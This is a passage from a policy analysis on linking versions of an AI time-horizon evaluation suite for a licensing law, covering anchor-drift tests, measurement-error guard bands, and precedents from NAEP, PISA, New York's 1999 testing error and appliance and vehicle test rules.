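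$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

Take an invented anchor with two bands.

| Result on the other anchors | Earlier systems: passes, failures | Newer systems: passes, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 10, 40 | 15, 35 |
| Higher band | 25, 25 | 32, 18 |

Here *α* is 14 divided by 8, or 1.75. Newer systems have 75% higher odds of succeeding on this task than earlier systems that do equally well on other tasks. The natural logarithm of 1.75 is 0.56, so the task has become 0.56 logits easier under a Rasch model.

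The testing company ETS multiplies the logarithm by −2.35 to put it on its own scale (Zwick, 2012, *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*). ETS ignores the sign and treats values below 1 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large if they are also statistically significant. Those limits equal 0.43 and 0.64 logits. A drift of 0.60 logits would score 1.41, which is moderate.

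The significance test assumes that candidates are independent, but 50 runs may come from only eight systems. With a dozen systems, many bands would also contain systems from only one group and so contribute nothing to the result. The ACT study *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that, even with large samples, many of the flags may be false when examiners flag only about 5% of questions. A regulator can use the odds ratio as a description but can't rely on its significance test.

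Examiners can also compare an anchor's two success curves directly. Steedle gives the formula, where *g* is the share of candidates at each ability:

$$d_j^2 = \sum_k \left[P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta_k) - P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta_k)\right]^2 g(\theta_k)$$

The sixth anchor's old difficulty is 2.4, and its new difficulty, converted with a constant of 0.50, is 1.8. If the weights *g* follow a standard normal curve centred on zero, the typical gap between the two curves is about 8 percentage points. It rises to about 13 points if *g* is centred on the legal line, at 2.0. As with curve matching, the regulator should centre the weights near the line. Steedle's comparison set the cut-off for this measure at the 95th percentile of past values, but a new regulator would have no past values.

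The usual limits do not agree on whether the sixth anchor has drifted.

| Measure | Sixth anchor | Usual limit | Has it drifted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust z | 5.2 | 1.96 or 2.7 | Yes |
| Ordinary z | 1.96 | 1.96 | Borderline |
| Displacement, all six anchors | 0.50 | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 | Yes, borderline or no |
| Displacement from the other five | 0.60 | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6 | Yes, yes or borderline |
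| Mantel-Haenszel on the ETS scale | 1.41 | 1 moderate, 1.5 large | Moderately |

### Removing anchors one at a time

South Carolina's linking protocol, as Huynh and Meyer describe it, first checks the anchors as a set. The two sets of difficulties must correlate at 0.95 or more, and the ratio of their standard deviations must be between 0.9 and 1.1. If both conditions hold, the state keeps every anchor, including any with a high robust z. If either fails, the state removes anchors from the largest robust z down, until both conditions hold or it has removed 20% of them.

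The six anchors in the example correlate at 0.99, but the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old is 0.86, which fails the check. Removing the sixth anchor brings the ratio to 0.98, which passes, so the process stops. That removal took out 17% of the anchors, and the cap would not have allowed a second.

Without the sixth anchor, the link constant is the mean of the other five differences, 0.50 instead of 0.60. The system's ability on the old scale falls from 2.05 to 1.95, and its horizon falls from 17.1 hours to 14.9 hours (2^3.9), which is below the 16-hour line. The unit from the mean/sigma method also falls from 1.16 to 1.02, so nearly all of the apparent stretch came from that one task.

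The limits of 0.9 and 1.1 come from a significance test and suit a set of roughly 40 anchors. With only six anchors, a ratio of 0.86 would not be statistically significant under the same test. A regulator with a different number of anchors should recalculate the limits.

According to the Winsteps manual, dropping an anchor shifts ability estimates by roughly its displacement divided by the number of remaining anchors. Here that is 0.50 divided by five, or 0.10 logits. With 70 anchors, one task that drifted by 0.60 logits would change horizons by about 1%. Twelve such tasks would have to drift in the same direction to shift the system's estimate as far as the sixth anchor does.

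Removing every anchor that looks suspicious can make the link less accurate. Steedle tested five methods of detecting drift on an ACT form that the company had calibrated twice, two years apart. Because the questions were the same, every score should have converted to itself. He repeatedly drew a quarter of the questions as anchors, applied each method, and measured the error. On the reading test, which had ten anchors, a chi-square test removed an average of 4.2 and left a typical error of 0.30 points. Robust z removed 1.8 and left 0.27. The Delta method, which plots old pass rates against new ones on a transformed scale and removes questions far from the line, removed 0.3 and left 0.22. The methods that removed the fewest anchors generally had the smallest error, and Steedle suggests the Delta method for programmes without historical data. His samples had more than 2,000 candidates, enough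 for the chi-square test to detect trivial differences.

A regulator can also reduce an outlier's influence without deleting it. Steedle cites a simulation in which a method based on least absolute values recovered the true conversion best. In the Rasch case, this means using the median difference as the link constant. The median of 0.525 puts the system at 15.5 hours, also under the line. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) develops a related method that needs no trusted anchors chosen in advance and offers some guarantees as long as fewer than half the questions have drifted. Like removal, these methods assume that the minority of tasks that disagree with the rest are wrong, which may be a mistake.

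### The 1986 reading anomaly

Because all these methods compare anchors with one another, they can't detect a change that makes every anchor harder by the same amount. Suppose a tighter token budget cut every system's odds of success by 40% on every task. The six differences and the link constant would stay the same, but the measured time horizon of the system in the example would fall from 17.1 hours to 8.4.

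Something similar happened to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), whose small changes of method were cited earlier as a warning against changing tasks and software together. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described plans for the next survey that included a new definition of age eligibility, a single testing period in spring instead of three points in the school year, and coverage of four subjects. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds read slightly better than before, while 9- and 17-year-olds had large losses.

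Officials saw these results in 1987 and did not believe them. According to Education Week (1990), they delayed the reading report until 1988 and then published it without comparisons with earlier years. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that a panel of experts had concluded that changes in the test's design and administration caused the drop, and that these changes might have hurt poorer students most. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented and argued that the decline was real.

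The officials could not settle the question by reanalysing the old data, so they collected more. In 1988 they gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students, a design they called a bridge (Education Week, 1988). Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the main analysis, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, in 1990, four years after the 1986 test. *Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, advises keeping the questions that measure change in identical test forms, because changes in where a question appears and how much time students have can hide small changes in ability.

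An AI task has no neighbouring questions to affect it, but it does have a time limit and a token budget, and a regulator that changes either for every task could produce its own anomaly. The regulator can build a bridge much more cheaply than NAEP did by rerunning its stored open-weight models on the old tasks under both sets of conditions. NAEP's next contract also required experimental trials of any new design before its adoption. A regulator should apply the same rule to its scaffold and infrastructure, even when the effect looks small, as it did in METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect.

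### When removal hides progress

Dropping the sixth anchor is right if its solution leaked, but may be wrong if newer systems have become better at that kind of work. Suppose the task represents optimisation problems, which make up a sixth of the suite, and newer systems have improved at them by 0.60 logits more than at everything else. This raises their average ability by an extra 0.10 logits, which the constant of 0.60 includes and the constant of 0.50 leaves out. The correct horizon would then be 17.1 hours, and dropping the anchor would let a system that needs a licence go without one.

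School examiners face the same ambiguity. O'Neill and colleagues describe a question about HIV that would have tested obscure immunology in 1986 and current events in 1992. The title of Sukin's (2010) dissertation, *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, suggests that drift may be evidence of what schools have taught. In 2006, reading proficiency among Florida's third-graders rose unusually sharply. The testing institute Buros concluded that the most likely reason was that the anchor questions had changed position, but that some real learning had probably contributed and no one could fully separate the two effects.

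METR's check for leaked tasks has this problem too. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it below an eight-hour threshold. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. In effect, METR removed 34 tasks because they were exposed, regardless of how models had performed on them. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed 28 of the 34 on every run. On the other six, the two models' success rates were as follows.

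| Public task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solve contest problems in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: predict a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: a small research comparison | 0% | 0% |

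On the four RE-Bench problems, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97%. At METR's typical slope, the general improvement between the two models would have raised it to only about 40 or 45%. Any of the drift tests would detect a jump this large.

The gain still doesn't prove that the solutions leaked, because Anthropic denies it and the model is also strong on other optimisation problems. The public tasks that Opus 4.5 always passed can't help settle the question, because a leak could not have raised their scores. Only six tasks are left that can. A developer and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether a regulator should count such a gain as real.

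The best way to tell a real improvement from a leak is to check unseen tasks of the same kind. The regulator already has results on such tasks from the overlap run, because the task blueprint requires each new suite version to include tasks from every field and type of work. If newer systems have a similar advantage on the unseen optimisation tasks, the improvement is real and the anchor should stay. If the advantage is limited to the anchor, a leak is more likely. With eight unseen tasks, four newer systems and eight older ones, at six runs each, the standard error of the estimated advantage would be about 0.3 logits. An advantage of 0.60 logits would be about twice that, so the check could detect it but would often miss a smaller one.

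Wrong answers are sometimes stronger evidence of exposure. Land and Bikel found that one model, built to judge other models' answers, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the questions they had identified as mislabelled, while similar models agreed on 38%. A model is unlikely to arrive at so many wrong answers independently. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the cause was accidental contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

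### Differences between model families and generations

An unchanged task can be harder for one developer's systems than for another's, so the regulator may mistake a change in its reference panel for drift in the task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 language models on a set of reasoning problems. Two large models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers in 5,761, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

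Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much rankings depend on questions that favor some model families over others. They grouped models into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, picked the half of each benchmark's questions on which families of equal ability differed least, and rescored other models on just those questions. The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47% swapped places on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25% for random halves with the same mix of content and difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, no more pairs swapped with the chosen half than with a random one. No family gained consistently across benchmarks.

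The system in the example is only 0.05 logits above the line, a success rate of just over 51% on a typical 16-hour task. That is close to the margin at which Zheng and Yang found so many reversals, although their benchmarks are short multiple-choice questions and their models are open. A regulator with a dozen systems can't run their analysis, which used between 204 and 673 models per benchmark, but it can keep the mix of developers in its panel the same from one refresh to the next.

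Evidence on how stable task difficulty is across generations of models is thinner. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model lines on fixed sets of 200 questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between releases, compared with about 2 expected from sampling noise, and nearly half of the changes were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51% to 25% in one step. Newer reference systems can therefore do worse than the old ones on some tasks, so a few anchors could appear to drift when the regulator replaces its panel. The models were small, and the study did not estimate the difficulty of individual questions.

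Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did estimate it in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, but across translations instead of generations. They calibrated the same mathematics questions in 11 languages with 102 models. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1, agreement between languages was 0.54 on which questions were hard, but only 0.19 on how sharply each question separated strong models from weak ones. This supports using a Rasch model, which relies only on difficulty. The remaining instability came from particular questions that changed when translated, so removing a few of them could help.

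### Fixing the rules before the results

In the example, defensible methods give 17.1, 15.5 or 14.9 hours, and the legal limit falls between the highest and lowest of these figures. If the regulator chose a method after seeing them, a developer could accuse it of picking one that produced a violation, or a critic could accuse it of avoiding one, and either accusation would be hard to rebut. The regulator should therefore publish its drift rules before the overlap run begins.

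For a suite with 70 anchors, a reasonable rule would flag a task only if its robust z exceeds 2.7 and it has drifted at least 0.5 logits from the remaining anchors. The first condition allows for noise, and the second keeps the regulator from removing tasks over tiny differences. The rule should also specify the quartile formula, the rounding and the order of removal, since the example shows that each could change the result in a close case.

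The regulator should then look for a cause before it removes any anchor. If scoring was corrected, it should rescore the old runs and recalculate the difference. If the scaffold or infrastructure changed, it should measure the effect on its stored models and correct for it. If neither explains the drift, it should check whether newer systems have also improved on unseen tasks of the same kind, then keep the anchor if they have and remove it if they have not. Legislators should set the default for unclear evidence, because removing the anchor is more cautious for developers and keeping it is more cautious for public safety.

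With a 20% cap, the regulator could remove up to 14 of the 70 anchors, leaving at least 56, which is more than the 46 that the textbook rule requires. If more than 14 looked suspect, the problem would probably be wider than a few leaks. The regulator should then set the anchors aside and link the versions through its stored reference systems while it investigates.

The staff who review the anchors should not know which systems are near the regulatory threshold or how removing each anchor would affect them. They need only the reference systems' results to do the check. The regulator should then publish the link constant with and without every removed anchor. In the example, if newer systems show no special advantage on unseen tasks like the sixth anchor, the rule removes that anchor. The official constant is then 0.50 and the system's horizon is 14.9 hours. The regulator also publishes the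 horizon with the anchor included, which is 17.1 hours.

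## Deciding whether a system is over the line

After the regulator removes the drifted anchor, the system in the example has an ability of 1.95 logits and a horizon of 14.9 hours. The line is at 16 hours, or 2.0 logits. If the regulator repeated the whole process with different tasks, it would almost certainly get a different figure, possibly on the other side of the line. Before ruling on the system, the regulator has to estimate how large the error could be, and the law has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

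### The error budget

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons. Its suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours, so a horizon depends heavily on which types of task happen to be common at a given length. The resulting uncertainty intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

Suppose the system's ability in the example has a standard error of 0.30 logits, covering both the choice of tasks and the noise between runs. Half a logit is one doubling of task length, so this is about a factor of 1.5 in the horizon. The noise between runs would be only about 0.06 logits with the 230-task design, six runs per task and exactly known task difficulties. Independent errors add as squares, so unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 0.30 to 0.29. Halving it would take roughly four times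 as many tasks.

The link error comes from the disagreement between anchors. If *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences between old and new difficulties, the standard error of the link constant is

$$u_{\text{link}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The five remaining anchors have differences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.079, so the link error is about 0.035 logits. With the sixth anchor included, it would be 0.10. The combined standard error is

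$$u = \sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.035^2} = 0.302$$

so the link adds almost nothing to the uncertainty about this one system. Real anchors would agree less well than these five, but a regulator would also have more of them. With 70 anchors and the 12-system panel, the link error would be between 0.04 and 0.07 logits, depending on whether the same systems supplied both sets of difficulties.

| Source of error | Likely size | What reduces it |
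|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 each way in METR's intervals; nearly all of the 0.30 logits in the example | More tasks |
| Noise between runs | About 0.06 logits at six runs per task | More runs |
| Link error | 0.035 logits in the example | More anchors |
| Human times | Perhaps a 30% overestimate of frontier horizons, with a range from 0 to 60% | Better timings of the old tasks |
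| Choice of curve | A cut of up to 35% in recent models' 50% horizons | A curve chosen in advance |

The 0.302 figure leaves out human times and the choice of curve because they tend to shift all strong systems in the same direction instead of scattering results around the truth. The regulator handles them by fixing the conversion to hours and the curve before any testing.

### How much the curve matters

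METR's logistic curve makes very confident predictions about short tasks. If it predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the system passes only 90%, fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. As with noisy human times, this lengthens a strong system's 50% horizon.

METR tried eleven alternatives to its logistic fit on Claude Opus 4.6. Some kept the logistic shape but gave every system the same slope, or capped success at 99.5% so that an occasional failure on a trivial task would not be treated as nearly impossible. Others used curves with thicker tails, or minimised squared errors, which gives surprising failures less influence. The simplest took a rolling average of success rates over tasks within a factor of two in length. The reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates for older models,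 whose horizons are well within the suite's range of task lengths, generally changed less.

METR notes that the results mostly stayed within its confidence intervals. That is less reassuring for a regulator than for a researcher, because most of the alternatives moved the 50% horizon in the same direction. In the example, a 35% cut in the horizon equals 0.31 logits, slightly more than the standard error of the system's ability. A system with a measured horizon of 24 hours would drop to 15.6 hours and no longer need a licence. If a regulator changed its curve at the same time as its tasks, every frontier system could fall below the licensing threshold even though none of them had changed.

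Under the Rasch model with fixed task difficulties, a system's estimated ability depends only on how many runs it passes in total (weighted, if the regulator weights its tasks), so an extra pass always raises the estimate. Under METR's curve, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR changed the model's failures on short tasks to successes. Careless slips still lower the Rasch estimate somewhat. If a system near the 16-hour line lost 1% of its passes to them, its estimated ability would fall by about 0.04 logits, which would shorten its estimated horizon by about 5%.

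### A 43% chance

If the errors are normally distributed and the regulator knows nothing else about the system, the chance that its true ability is above the line is

$$P(\text{over}) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.95 - 2.0}{0.302}\right) = \Phi(-0.17) \approx 0.43$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The official estimate puts the system under the line, but the chance that it is really over is 43%. If the regulator had kept the sixth anchor, the estimate would have been 2.05 and the chance 56%. The decision about that anchor reversed the official result while changing the evidence only a little.

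To say with 95% confidence that a system is over or under the 16-hour line, the regulator needs an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors from the line, which is 0.50 logits, or one doubling of the time horizon. It can therefore call a system under the line only if the estimate is about 8 hours or less, and over the line only if the estimate is about 32 hours or more.

| Measured horizon | Chance that the true horizon is over 16 hours |
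|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5% |
| 12 hours | 25% |
| 14.9 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 83% |
| 32 hours | 95% |

These margins are realistic. On METR's enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate is 1.9 times the lower end, and the upper end is 2.3 times the estimate. The equivalent interval in the example runs from 6.6 to 34 hours, a factor of 2.3 each way. METR's data could not show whether Claude Opus 4.5 was over any line between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. When the estimate still came from the old suite, the researcher who wrote METR's January note on limitations had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

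The inconclusive range, from 8 to 32 hours, spans two doublings. If time horizons double every four months, a rate between METR's two January estimates for recent systems, the frontier would take about eight months to cross it. With four times as many tasks, the range would shrink to between 11 and 23 hours, which would still take about four months to cross.

Comparing systems with each other could also narrow the inconclusive range. According to the January note, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single horizons, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. A law could therefore set its line at the ability of a stored reference system. If the errors of the two systems correlated at 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be 0.19 logits instead of 0.30, and the inconclusive range would run from about 10 to 25 hours. At a correlation of 0.5 there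 would be no gain, because the reference system's own error would offset the benefit of the correlation. The regulator would also need to be able to run the reference system for as long as the law was in force.

### Who bears the doubt

Inspectors of scales, radar guns and factory parts have the same problem. Their standard guide is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and reproduced by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide separates the legal limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called a guard band, and its direction determines which side bears the risk from measurement uncertainty.

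With no guard band, the two limits coincide. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both parties accept the risk of error. An item that measures exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being on the wrong side. Legal metrology has used this rule to verify measuring instruments, but only where twice the standard error is no more than a third of the largest permitted error. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, warns that a simple acceptance criterion is not a valid decision rule on its own.

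Guarded acceptance protects the public by placing a guard band inside the legal limit, so an item passes only if its measurement is within the limit by at least the width of the band. One international standard for manufactured parts sets the band at two standard errors by default, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part below 2.3%.

Guarded rejection places the guard band outside the limit, which protects the person or company facing a penalty. The guide illustrates this with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. The standard error of a horizon in the example is about 50%, so a regulator that wanted the same certainty would have to wait for a measured horizon of 58 hours.

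At the more modest 95%, the rules treat the example as follows.

| Rule | A system needs a licence if it measures | Who bears the doubt | The 14.9-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | 16 hours or more | Developer and public | No licence needed |
| Guarded acceptance: the developer must show that the system is under the line | More than about 8 hours | Developer | Licence needed |
| Guarded rejection: the regulator must show that the system is over the line | About 32 hours or more | Public | No licence needed |

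Both guard bands have serious drawbacks. Under guarded acceptance, a system with a true horizon of 8 hours would need a licence half the time, and one with a true horizon of 4 hours would still need one 5% of the time. Under guarded rejection, a system with a true horizon of 32 hours would avoid the licence requirement half the time, and one with a true horizon of 64 hours would still avoid it 5% of the time. If horizons double every four months, guarded acceptance in effect applies the law to frontier systems about four months early, and guarded rejection about four months late. Guarded rejection also needs a task suite that can reliably measure a horizon of 32 hours, while METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

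The guide leaves the choice of acceptance limit to policy because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the worst outcome of a wrong decision is that a developer files unnecessary paperwork, guarded acceptance does little harm. For a criminal penalty or a permanent ban, a court would probably expect something closer to the standard used for speeding tickets. The choice is hardest when a legislature imposes a ban because it fears irreversible harm. Wrongly banning a system and wrongly allowing one are then both serious mistakes, and the evidence for a single system can't keep both unlikely.

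The guide also mentions measuring again as an option, but this helps only if the rule prevents developers from picking their best result. Under shared risk, a system with a true horizon of 24 hours has a 17% chance of measuring under 16 hours. If its developer could take three tests with fresh tasks and keep the lowest score, the chance would rise to 42%. The regulator should average all the measurements, which also reduces the error.

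According to the guide, wrong decisions are rare when a manufacturer seldom makes items close to the limit. A developer that knows where the line is has an incentive to build systems just below it, so a regulator should expect more close cases, and therefore more mistakes, than past releases would suggest.

Guard bands cover only random error. The guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for every known systematic effect, such as a radar always reading 3 km/h too high. A biased link between suite versions is also a systematic effect, and a wide guard band can hide it without removing it.

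### Link errors over many refreshes

An error in the link constant shifts the results of every system tested on the new version by the same amount. The error cancels when the regulator compares two of those systems, but not when it compares one of them with the line. More runs don't reduce the error, and neither does testing more systems after the regulator has set the constant.

PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds' skills in mathematics, reading and science, has handled this problem for years. Each round shares some questions with earlier ones. In 2015, PISA moved to computers, adopted a more flexible statistical model and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. It did not recalculate its old results. Instead, it adds the uncertainty from linking when it tests whether a country's score has changed:

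$$u_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{earlier}}^2 + u_{\text{later}}^2 + u_{\text{link}}^2}$$

PISA publishes these link errors alongside its results. They matter most for averages over many countries, because averaging largely cancels the sampling errors but not the link error. If the link error were 3 points (an invented figure), a change would have to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant, even with no sampling error. Up to 2018, the OECD average had never moved by more than four points in mathematics or five in reading between consecutive rounds, so none of those changes would have been significant. The 2022 falls of almost 15 points in mathematics and about 10 in reading would have been, as would the further falls of 9 and 14 points that OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports.

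The method for calculating a link error is open to dispute. PISA changed its method in 2015, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, found that the new figure captures different kinds of uncertainty and model error from the old one, rather than generalising it. The 0.035 in the example measures only how far the anchors disagree, and leaves out the choice of how to treat the drifted anchor. Taking the median of all six differences instead of removing that anchor would move the link constant by 0.025.

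Each refresh also adds another link between the latest version and the legal line. If each link has an error of *u* and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total over *k* links is *u*√*k*. If every link has the same bias *u*, the total is *ku*. The table starts from *u* = 0.035 logits.

| Refreshes | Independent errors | Effect on horizon | Same bias each time | Effect on horizon |
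|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 logits | 5% | 0.035 logits | 5% |
| 4 | 0.07 logits | 10% | 0.14 logits | 21% |
| 8 | 0.10 logits | 15% | 0.28 logits | 47% |
| 16 | 0.14 logits | 21% | 0.56 logits | 117% |

A regulator that refreshed its suite twice a year would reach eight links in four years. By then, independent errors in the links would add up to 0.10 logits, as large as the shift from the drifted anchor that moved the example system across the line. This would still have little effect on a single measurement, raising the combined standard error from 0.302 to 0.316 and widening the inconclusive range from 8–32 hours to about 7.8–33 hours.

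An error of 0.10 logits is a fifth of a doubling, or about 24 days of frontier progress if time horizons double every four months. That error is easy to accept if the law is meant to catch systems at roughly the right time, but harder to accept for a developer whose system is on the wrong side of the line because of it.

A shared bias is more worrying because it would grow in proportion to the number of refreshes, reaching 68 days after eight. It could easily arise. If some anchors leak before every refresh and the drift checks miss them, each link overstates horizons a little, and the law becomes stricter than legislators intended. If the regulator keeps removing anchors on which newer systems have really improved, each link understates horizons and the law becomes looser.

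The regulator can look for a shared bias by occasionally linking the newest version directly to the first and comparing the result with the chain of links. Suppose the direct link and the chain after eight refreshes each have a standard error of about 0.10 logits. The difference between them then has a standard error of about 0.14, so a shared bias totaling 0.28 logits would be just large enough to detect, at two standard errors. The check requires reference systems or tasks that are still informative on both versions, and there may be few of them after four years of rapid progress.

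### The 1999 summer-school error

In 1999, New York City sent nearly 40,000 third- and sixth-graders to summer school solely because of their results on a CTB/McGraw-Hill test. The New York Times (2001) later reported that a programming error in the equating made that year's test look easier than the previous year's, so the software required more correct answers for the same national ranking. The error affected only the conversion of correct raw scores into rankings.

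About 8,700 pupils were put on the summer-school list by mistake, according to White (1999), and other counts range from 8,600 to nearly 9,000. The city held back nearly 3,500 of them, who had either not attended or failed a second test, until it learned of the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Schools Learn Perils of Using a Single Test* reports that the affected pupils had scored just below the cut-off and that only about 3% of the data behind the conversion was wrong. The city also replaced five of its 32 district superintendents, partly because of their students' scores. It had believed that reading results were flat, but the corrected average had risen by five percentage points.

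The error varied along the scale. A Boston College report, which Education Week summarised, found that it made rankings too low at the low end, where New York had put its cut-off. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a link that is accurate on average but wrong near 16 hours, so it should estimate the link error near the line as well as for the whole suite. Even a narrow guard band below the New York cut-off would probably have kept most of the wrongly listed pupils out of summer school, although it would not have corrected the scores.

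A statistician in Tennessee saw that two thirds of the state's scores had fallen and asked CTB, the testing company, to check. Four months before New York heard of the problem, Tennessee told CTB that its rankings were wrong, according to the Associated Press' *Student Testing Company Was Warned of Problems* (1999). CTB's first review was incomplete, and a much larger sample revealed the fault. CTB's president learned of it on 20 July, two weeks into summer school, and told New York City on 9 September. By then the error had turned up in five states as well as the city. *Error Affects Test Results In Six States* (Viadero, 1999) lists about 1.1 million test-takers in those places.

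The following year, a fault in the test overstated scores instead. The city's testing director told Education Week he was confident that no pupil had moved up a grade improperly, because schools had also considered attendance and classwork.

In New York, the mistake hurt people who could see that something was wrong. The same mistake in an AI suite would make the new version wrongly appear easier than the old one, which would understate every horizon and let some systems escape the law. Every developer would benefit, so none would have a reason to report the mistake.

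## Writing suite changes into the law

For decades, regulators of household appliances and cars have changed the test methods used to enforce fixed legal limits. They have had to decide whether to adjust the limit or the result, and whether a product approved under the old test stays approved. A time-horizon law would raise the same questions, although cars and appliances change far more slowly than AI systems.

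### Appliance standards that move with the test

U.S. federal standards limit the energy or water that many household products may use, and the Secretary of Energy prescribes the laboratory procedure for measuring it. The U.S. Code's *Test procedures* (42 U.S.C. 6293) requires the Secretary to review each procedure at least every seven years. If an amended procedure would change a product's measured energy use, the Secretary must amend the standard in the same rulemaking. To do so, the Secretary uses the new procedure to measure a representative sample of products that only just comply with the existing standard. The average result becomes the new standard.

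Suppose a product may use 500 units of energy a year, and three models that only just comply measure 540, 550 and 560 under a new procedure. The new limit is their average, 550, so the third model fails although nobody has altered it. Averaging in this way would make roughly half of the barely compliant models fail, so the statute treats any model that complied on the day before the change as still complying. Later revisions of that model keep this protection if their energy use stays the same.

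This method leaves the agency little discretion. It also separates technical corrections from policy, because the Secretary must still decide separately whether standards should become stricter. The U.S. Code applies the same adjustment rule to some test procedures for industrial equipment.

The method needs products very close to the limit, and there are too few AI systems to guarantee that any will be. Among the systems measured on both suites in METR's January comparison, o3 was the closest below a two-hour limit, with a horizon of 94 minutes on the old suite and 121 minutes on the new one. If a regulator had used o3 as its barely compliant product, the new limit would have been 121 minutes. But o3 was 26 minutes below the old limit, so the change would have lowered the capability the law allows to o3's level. A regulator should instead estimate the relationship between the suites from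 systems on both sides of the limit.

### Europe's new driving test

On 1 September 2017, the European Union began replacing its old laboratory test for cars (the NEDC) with a new one (the WLTP), according to Europalov's Norwegian note on the rules, *CO2-utslippsstandarder for personbiler*. Carmakers' legal targets for the average CO2 emissions of the cars they sold were based on the old test.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) kept the existing targets and converted results from the new test, the WLTP, to the scale of the old one, the NEDC. The regulation provides a "correlation tool", a simulation model that links the two tests. From 2017 to 2020, the European Commission calculated each manufacturer's average from NEDC values, even for cars approved under the WLTP. Authorities also collected WLTP figures during this period. Under the Commission's parallel rules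 for vans, each vehicle's certificate carries its own WLTP value.

From 2021 the EU converted the targets themselves to the new test. It multiplied each manufacturer's old target by the ratio between that manufacturer's average WLTP and NEDC results in 2020. For example, a hypothetical carmaker with a target of 95 grams per kilometre and 2020 averages of 96 on the old test and 115 on the new one would get a new target of 95 × 115/96, or about 114 grams. If it had raised its new-test average to 120, its target would have been 119. A formula based on a company's own results therefore rewards it for a bad new-test result in the reference year. A horizon law with developer-specific conversions would have the same weakness, because a developer that underperformed on the old suite would get a more generous threshold on the new one. A single conversion for all developers, estimated from reference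 systems, removes most of that incentive.

The Commission also had to revise the conversion method while it was in use. It first aligned the procedure for cars with the one for vans. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1002* (2018) then changed the procedure again, after some experience with it, to "clarify and simplify" it. A legislature that wrote a linking method into the statute itself would need a new act for each revision.

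### A correction factor for a new fuel

The closest parallel to a link constant comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in 2014 adopted a test gasoline closer to what drivers were buying. The old test fuel contained no ethanol, while the gasoline on sale contained about 10%. The new fuel contains less carbon per unit of energy, so the same car emits slightly less CO2 on it, which would make the emission standard slightly easier to meet.

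EPA's *Vehicle Test Procedure Adjustments for Tier 3 Certification Test Fuel* (2020) proposed a correction based on eleven vehicles, each tested on both the old and new test fuels. The fuel change had such a small effect that ordinary test variation could have hidden it. In some evaluations, the agency had accepted differences of up to 3% between repeated tests. It therefore used the same driver and test site for each vehicle and completed the vehicle's tests on one fuel within a single working week. Some stakeholders asked EPA to use the data that manufacturers already submit for certification, but it declined because those tests rarely control such conditions.

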